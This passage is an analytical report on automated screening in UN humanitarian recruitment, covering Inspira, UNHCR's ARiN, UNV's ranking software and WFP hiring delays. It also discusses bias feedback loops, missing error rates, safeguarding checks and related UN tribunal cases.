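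The 9.6% covers only promotions that people chose to challenge, so it is not an error rate for the whole round. The case also does not show whether the mistakes came from the AI, the tests themselves, the way the provider combined them or the lack of a panel. But the 11 reversals still revealed a problem with the design. The Commissioner advised agencies to consider running another selection method in parallel when they first use AI-assisted or automated selection, which would let them find such problems before promoting anyone.

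Appeals were slow and expensive to handle. The Commissioner aims to finish most reviews within eight to 12 weeks. Only two staff normally handled the applications, and Services Australia paid for two more for six months. The right to appeal was also narrow. It covered only permanent public servants below a certain grade who had applied for the same location, and only when the person promoted was also a permanent public servant. An outside applicant whom the video stage had wrongly rejected could not appeal.

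## Automated screening in humanitarian recruitment

Aid agencies recruit for emergencies that can start without warning, and one advert may draw hundreds of applications from many countries. Recruiters have to compare degrees from different education systems and read CVs often written in a second or third language. Several UN bodies have used software to screen applications for years. Their public descriptions of the software cover how it works and where people review the results, but include very little about how often it is wrong.

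The most obvious pressure is the number of applications. The United Nations' *Ways forward in the implementation of human resources management reforms* (2022) reports that the UN Secretariat received an average of between 301 and 360 applications per vacancy from 2017 to 2019. The average fell to 188 in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. In *ARiN UNHCR's Artificial Intelligence in Talent Management*, Thomas and Rankin (2019) counted 59,000 applications in 2018 for international jobs and talent pools at UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. One recruiter spending three minutes on each would need about 74 working weeks to read them.

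Budget cuts have since left fewer people to do that reading. According to the *HLCM 50th Session Final Report* (2025) from CEB, the board of heads of UN organisations, humanitarian bodies expected to lose between 13% and 28% of their staff from 2024 onwards, and some expected to lose more.

### Slow hiring at the World Food Programme

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, took an average of 226 days to hire an international professional, nearly twice its benchmark of 120. The figure comes from an internal audit that WFP (2025) issued in December 2025.

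Part of the gap comes from how WFP counted the time. The benchmark runs from the day an agency posts a vacancy to the day it chooses someone. WFP started counting when a department asked the recruitment team to fill a job, before the advert was ready, and stopped when the team passed the file to the contracts unit. Hiring freezes also left some vacancies on hold. For 2023, the team's tracker had usable data on only about half of international recruitments.

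Recruiters screened applications by hand and had few tools for filtering them. Their team shrank from 38 people in 2023 to 12 in 2025. Hiring also dropped, from 459 recruitments in 2023 to 183 in 2024, so recruitments per team member fell slightly, from about 12 to 10. But the team also had to manage more than 1,000 paused recruitments and 656 waiver requests.

Automated screening would probably reduce the delays only slightly, judging by the auditors' figures for each stage of international recruitment.

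| Stage | Average days |
|---|---|
| Preparing and posting the vacancy | 56 |
| Longlisting | 9 |
| Shortlisting | 21 |
| Technical assessment | 35 |
| Interviews | 40 |
| Selection memo | 20 |
| Approval | 23 |

These stages add up to 204 days, not 226, probably because the auditors had stage data for fewer recruitments. Software that produced a longlist instantly would save nine days. If it also replaced the hiring manager's shortlisting, it would save 30 days, and the remaining stages would still take 174 days. Much of the delay came from hiring managers who were slow to prepare or mark tests and from approvals that staff handled by email. The better argument for automated screening at WFP is that it would free recruiters for other work, such as following up with those managers.

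It also wouldn't correct inconsistent decisions later in the process. WFP had no standard pass mark for technical tests, and the auditors found that managers sometimes changed the mark after the test without recording why.

According to the audit's summary, the recruitment team will use AI tools to automate candidate screening, subject to oversight. WFP formally agreed to a more cautious step, a feasibility study due by 30 June 2026 that includes exploring AI tools to screen applications, create technical tests and help write interview questions. The audit predates that deadline, so it can't show whether WFP went on to automate its screening. A global hiring freeze was still in force when the auditors reported.

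The study concerns Workday's software, which WFP began using in 2024 and which is at the centre of the *Mobley* lawsuit. In the lawsuit, Workday argues that its customers choose and configure the features. WFP should therefore expect to be held responsible for the results, rather than Workday, if it switches on automated screening.

### Inspira at the UN Secretariat

The UN Secretariat already has the automatic filter that WFP lacks. Its application system, Inspira, also serves OCHA, the office that coordinates humanitarian relief. When someone applies, Inspira checks their years of experience, level of education, languages and answers to any eliminatory questions. According to the United Nations manual for recruiters, as it stood in May 2023, the application then gets one of three results:

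- "Screen" means that the applicant passed every rule, and the application goes to the hiring manager.
- "Reject" means that the applicant failed at least one rule, admitted to not meeting a requirement or left a required question blank. The hiring manager never receives the application.
- "HR Assessment Required" means that a recruiter must review the application before the hiring manager can see it.

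The hiring manager then reads the applications that got through and sorts them into "not suitable", a longlist and a shortlist.

Suppose the nurse with the eight-month gap started work exactly five years ago and applies for a clinic job that requires five years' experience. The gap leaves the nurse with four years and four months of experience, so Inspira rejects the application before a hiring manager can consider it. A manager might have decided that the nurse's experience on a children's ward made up for the missing months.

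Manual review doesn't help applicants who narrowly miss an experience requirement either, because that is not on the United Nations list of reasons for it. The list includes having a close relative at the UN, being on a temporary promotion, having left a UN job for an unusual reason and having a criminal record. These cases need a person because the staff rules are complicated or the facts are sensitive. Inspira therefore sends cases to a person when there is doubt about whether the UN may hire someone, rather than about whether they could do the job.

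According to the library record for the United Nations' *Staff selection system* (2025), new selection rules took effect on 1 October 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

#### What the UN found wrong with its own rules

In a 2022 review, the UN concluded that its hiring relied too heavily on years of experience and level of education to predict performance. It found that automatically rejecting people on those grounds alone excludes qualified applicants who could show their skills in other ways. In effect, the UN acknowledged that Inspira wrongly rejects some applicants, although it did not estimate how many.

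The language rule has a different weakness. At the time of the review, hiring managers could ask for someone "fluent" in a language or with "knowledge of" it, without explanation, and applicants rated themselves. A modest applicant who chose "knowledge of" French for a job that required fluency would be screened out. An overconfident applicant would pass the screening and might fail the interview, so the UN would notice that applicant's mistake but not the modest one's.

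UN Today, the organisation's staff magazine, reports that this rule disproportionately affects underrepresented groups because gender and culture influence how people rate themselves. Older United Nations figures only partly support that claim. The UN sets a target range for the number of staff from each country. Language alone ruled out 30% of applicants from countries within their range, but only 24% from underrepresented countries and 22% from countries with no staff in the relevant posts. These figures don't show whether the rule disadvantages women or people from particular regions, and they leave out applicants who failed both the language rule and another one.

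Experience and language requirements together produced large regional differences. Among applicants from unrepresented and underrepresented countries, 64.7% of Eastern Europeans passed the eligibility screen, compared with 48% of Africans. That ratio of 0.74 would be a warning sign in US practice. The table compares African applicants with those from Latin America and the Caribbean, for whom the UN also published a shortlisting rate.

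| | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the eligibility screen | 48% | 62.1% | 0.77 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of all applicants | 2.5% | 5.2% | 0.48 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of those who passed | 5.2% | 8.4% | 0.62 |

The last row is calculated from the other two and assumes that they cover the same applicants, which the UN's report doesn't make clear. If they do, hiring managers widened the gap more than the software did. The gap grew again at the test and interview stage, where candidates from Western Europe and other states in the same UN group were 2.9 times as likely as African candidates to be recommended.

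None of these figures is an error rate. Some rejected applicants lacked the language or experience the job needed, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But nothing in the figures suggests that human review offset the software's effect on African applicants, and human review could not have helped those Inspira had already rejected.

The UN's answer is a reform programme called Staff Selection 2.0. It would screen on years of experience and education only when they correspond to knowledge or skills the job requires. It would also check each stage of hiring for differences between groups, which the UN could not do in real time. Progress has been slow, partly for lack of money. The UN's internal auditors, OIOS, reported in *Audit of implementation of the People Strategy in the Secretariat* (2025) that eight of the programme's nine projects were under way in January 2025 and one had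 not begun. The UN expected to finish in 2026. A committee advising the General Assembly has since called for faster work, according to a United Nations transcript.

### ARiN at UNHCR

UNHCR built its own tool, ARiN, because it had struggled to automate screening in its existing HR system and thought outside products were too expensive. It used ARiN for its talent pools, groups of pre-screened candidates for particular kinds of job. An applicant who is wrongly screened out of a pool can miss more than one vacancy, because recruiters may draw on the same pool many times.

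Thomas and Rankin, who worked on recruitment and HR systems at UNHCR, describe how ARiN screened applications. Each night, the HR system sent ARiN any new or updated applications. ARiN checked the applicant's education, calculated their years of experience and assessed whether that experience was relevant to the pool. Recruiters then accepted the result or marked it as an exception. Only validated results went back to the HR system for the next stage of vetting.

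ARiN assessed relevance using a model that UNHCR had trained on sample applications. One component was a "bag of words", which records how often each word appears and ignores word order. This is quick, but it gives almost the same result for "supervised a protection officer" and "supervised by a protection officer". A recruiter reading the CV would see at once that only the first phrase describes managing someone.

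UNHCR lists anonymisation, attention to gender and nationality, and human oversight among ARiN's safeguards. The oversight covered both the sample applications and the results that UNHCR fed back into the system. Recruiters were therefore both correcting individual mistakes and training the model. Suppose ARiN misclassified ten of 100 applications and a busy recruiter caught two. The other eight would return to the model labelled as correct, making it more likely to repeat those mistakes.

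Thomas and Rankin don't report how long recruiters spent on each application, how many exceptions they marked or whether they read the applications ARiN considered irrelevant. But they acknowledge in their list of lessons that the "machine is making decisions", so an employer has to settle whether and how to validate them.

It's unclear whether UNHCR still uses ARiN. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resources* (2024), FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, described ARiN as in use in February 2024 and reported that UNHCR made no decision based on an algorithm alone. But FICSA relied on UNHCR's own documents, including one from 2019, so its report is weak evidence of what recruiters were doing in 2024.

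### Ranking at UN Volunteers

The United Nations Volunteers programme (UNV), which places volunteers with UN bodies, uses software to rank applicants, not to reject them. According to UNV's *Refining AI for recruitment and exploring new opportunities*, software on its platform, launched in 2021, compares each candidate's profile and motivation statement with the assignment description and gives a matching score. Recruiters see all the applications in order of score and decide whom to shortlist.

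In about a year, the platform made more than 800,000 matches. People shortlisted over 30,000 applicants and selected 9,000. If each match was one application, there were about 89 applications for every person selected, and fewer than 4% of applications were shortlisted. Reading 89 applications at three minutes each would take almost four and a half hours, so a recruiter has good reason to start at the top of the list and stop after finding enough suitable people.

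UNV considers human control essential at this stage so that no AI bias or mistaken assumption "goes undetected". But human control protects only applicants whose applications the recruiter reads. The effect of the ranking can also grow over time because UNV uses recruiters' choices to improve the model.

Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, are equally suitable, and recruiters shortlist 30% of the applications they read from each. The model scores group A higher, perhaps because they use the same phrases as the assignment description. Recruiters therefore read 90% of group A's applications but only 30% of group B's. For each group,

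share shortlisted = share read × share of those read that the recruiter shortlists.

| | Group A read | Group A shortlisted | Group B read | Group B shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 27% | 30% | 9% |
| After retraining | 90% | 27% | 10% | 3% |

A model that treats everyone left off the shortlist as a poor match will learn that group A is three times as likely to succeed as group B. It then ranks group B lower, recruiters read fewer of that group's applications, and the next round of data shows a ninefold difference. The difference grows even though the recruiters have no bias of their own, and the data make the ranking seem right.

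The employer can prevent this by recording which applications recruiters open and leaving the unread ones out of the training data. In the example, both groups would then have a success rate of 30%. The employer can also shuffle the list for some assignments, to see whom recruiters choose when the order carries no information. UNV's articles don't mention either method or report how far down the list recruiters usually read.

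Before the launch, UNV's *Utilizing artificial intelligence for equitable and efficient volunteer selection* listed other controls. UNV would remove gender identifiers from the training data, hide applicants' photos and monitor the results for fairness. It would also exclude "exceptional decisions" from training for consistency. That could backfire if these decisions included cases where a recruiter chose someone from far down the list, because such cases are the most likely to correct a bad ranking.

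UNV later planned to have the software alert people whose profiles closely matched an assignment and encourage them to apply. Any bias in the scores would then also affect who applies.

### Missing error rates

The three systems leave different applicants without a human reader.

| System | What the software does | What people do | Who may go unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspira | Applies fixed rules | Decide the referred cases and assess everyone who passes | Applicants who fail a rule |
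| ARiN | Classified applications by relevance | Validated the results and marked exceptions | Unclear, as it depends on how recruiters validated |
| UNV's platform | Ranks applicants by matching score | Shortlist from the ranked list | Applicants near the bottom |

The UN's 2022 review, the UNHCR slides and the UNV articles don't report how often any of the screening software wrongly rejects or passes applicants. The published numbers cover volume and pass rates, which can't show whether the software passed the right people.

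The Secretariat could get a first estimate by sampling rejected applications. If a vacancy draws 300 applications and 60% pass, Inspira rejects about 120. At three minutes per application, reading 12 randomly chosen rejections from each of ten similar vacancies would take six hours in total.

### Speed, local candidates and character

The strongest claim for automation in aid work is that it could save lives. *AI in development recruitment* (Root, 2025), an article on the development news site Devex, quotes a World Health Organization (WHO) spokesperson who called AI "potentially life-saving" when an agency has to deploy staff quickly in an emergency. The spokesperson gave no figures. Nine days of longlisting, as at WFP, would matter in a cholera outbreak, but so would the weeks that tests, interviews and approvals take. Agencies can avoid most of that delay by assessing people before an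 emergency and keeping them on a roster, as WFP does, which also gives recruiters time to read the applications.

The recruiters and researchers Root interviewed were more worried about local candidates. Selin Nugent of Oxford Brookes University argued that many recruitment tools come from Western countries and may undervalue qualifications and experience from elsewhere. Some tools may also reject people with weaker language or digital skills, even for jobs that hardly need those skills. According to figures quoted in the article, only half of African countries teach computer skills at school, compared with a global average of 85%. A community health organiser with 15 years' experience and a badly formatted CV could therefore rank below a foreign graduate, even though aid agencies want local people to lead more of their programmes.

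This is a plausible concern, but the article doesn't test any tool on real applicants. Human interviewers can cause a similar problem. The UN's 2022 review found that its interviewers' focus on personal achievements disadvantaged candidates from more collectivist cultures, particularly in Africa and Asia. FICSA also warns that an algorithm from a society that rewards individual competition may work badly in a place that values cooperation. Replacing interviewers with software, or the reverse, wouldn't help local candidates unless the agency also changed what it was looking for.

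Everyone Root spoke to agreed that AI should not fully replace in-person interviews, because it can't judge character. The WHO spokesperson said that leading a health emergency or negotiating access for aid takes empathy and the ability to build trust across cultures. Some interviewees run recruitment agencies and so have a commercial interest in human recruiters, but their argument is sensible. It supports having a person interview the finalists much more than having a person read every CV, since a CV reveals little about character to anyone.

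Applicants' own use of AI makes the problem harder. The WHO spokesperson said public AI tools had sometimes made it more difficult to assess candidates fairly. FICSA's *Report of the Standing Committee on Human Resources Management* (2026) lists among its concerns applicants with little or no relevant knowledge who use AI to get jobs. It also warns that managers could use AI to justify cutting posts and increasing workloads. If an agency did that in its HR team, the remaining recruiters would have less time to review the software's output.

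### Safeguarding checks

Aid workers often control access to food, shelter or medicine, which gives an abuser power over people who can't easily refuse or complain. Preventing sexual exploitation is therefore an essential part of humanitarian recruitment. CV scores are almost useless for this because an abuser can have an excellent CV, perhaps with years of work in refugee camps.

Inspira automates a simpler task. According to the United Nations' *Staff Selection System* manual, applicants must answer screening questions about crimes, human rights violations, sexual exploitation and abuse, and workplace disciplinary proceedings. If an applicant declares a conviction or prosecution, Inspira sends the application to a senior recruiter, who examines the details. Software works well for this routing because it flags every declared case. A person needs to make the decision because they can distinguish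 someone prosecuted for assault from a human rights worker prosecuted by a repressive government.

But the flag depends on the applicant's honesty. Inspira also marks former UN staff for review unless they give "end of contract", "resignation" or "appointment expiration" as their reason for leaving. Someone who resigned just before an investigation could truthfully choose "resignation" and avoid this flag. If they also lied about the investigation, nothing in their answers would alert a recruiter.

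A former employer usually holds the misconduct information that a candidate's CV leaves out. Under the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, which many aid organisations have joined, a recruiting employer asks a candidate's previous employers whether they have records of sexual misconduct by that person. The check works only if those employers investigated complaints, kept the records and reply. If they do not reply, CV analysis cannot supply the missing information.

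Humanitarian recruitment is one case in which an employment gap deserves attention, because a candidate who was dismissed for abuse may leave that job off the CV. But most people with a gap have an innocent reason, such as caring for a parent. The recruiter should ask about the gap and check the dates with the employers on either side. A rule that rejects everyone with a gap excludes these innocent candidates and encourages abusers to invent a job to fill it.

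A personality test would be a poor substitute. WFP has agreed to introduce psychometric tests for some senior or sensitive roles, if it can afford them, though the audit doesn't suggest using them to predict abuse. Suppose two of 1,000 applicants are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous people and 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 52 applicants:

0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 998 ≈ 51.7.

Only about 3% of the 52 flagged applicants would be dangerous. Rejecting all 52 would be unfair to about 50 innocent people. An agency that relied on the test alone would still have a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous applicants (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Real tests would probably do much worse, because few employers have enough confirmed cases to develop a test from.

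Reference checks take time, so agencies are tempted to skip them in an emergency. A roster also helps here, because the agency can complete the checks in advance and repeat any that go out of date. Sharing checks between agencies would save more time, but it would also spread mistakes. If one agency wrongly cleared an abuser, every agency that accepted its check would do the same.

### UN principles, inspectors and tribunals

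In September 2022, the UN system published ethical principles requiring AI use to be justified, suited to its context and proportionate to a legitimate aim. FICSA quotes a passage stating that people should be "meaningfully informed" when AI makes or informs a decision that affects their rights or benefits, and should have access to the reasons. Because this includes decisions that AI only informs, the principle can apply even when a recruiter is involved, and an applicant near the bottom of UNV's list would have a good argument that it does.

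Someone rejected by Inspira could have a weaker claim to an explanation than someone rejected by an LLM like the one in the UN University's prototype. Inspira applies a fixed rule about years of experience, which is not AI in the usual sense, whereas an LLM clearly is. Yet Inspira gives applicants the least chance of human review.

FICSA wants more specific protections. It argues that employers should tell candidates which data an AI tool collects and who can see that data, get their informed consent, and have independent auditors check every stage for discrimination. The audits would probably help applicants most. Consent means little if the only alternative is not to apply, and most candidates can't judge a tool from a description of its data.

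The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices in the United Nations system* (August 2026), which covers 28 organisations, found that recruitment was slow, bureaucratic and widely seen as cumbersome. The inspectors concluded that AI could improve it but required human oversight, accountability, transparency and auditability. They made seven formal recommendations, and the report's measures include developing guidance on AI, monitoring recruitment times more closely and having organisations accept one another's recent reference and background checks. The guidance on AI would be most useful if it required agencies to measure false rejections.

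UN staff can challenge hiring decisions before the organisation's tribunals, but two recent judgments concerned decisions made by people, not software. In the first (UN Dispute Tribunal, 2025), a candidate applied for a Secretariat job in January 2024. The hiring manager read the application and decided not to shortlist it, and the candidate received a generic email from Inspira in March. The tribunal noted that the UN has broad discretion over appointments, did not find the decision unlawful, and rejected the claim.

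The second case is the UN Appeals Tribunal's *2025-UNAT-1574, Johnstone Summit Oketch* (2025). OCHA advertised a job and received about 151 applications, then chose someone from its roster without considering the staff member who brought the case or many of the other applicants. Again, people made the choice, and the tribunal held that the rules allowed it. The case shows that applications can go unread even without screening software, when managers decide they already have a suitable candidate.

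Neither judgment addresses whether Inspira's rules rejected someone by mistake. Such a case would be hard to bring, because applicants can't tell from a generic email whether they were rejected by a rule or a manager. It would be even harder for outside applicants, since the tribunals generally hear cases only from current and former staff.
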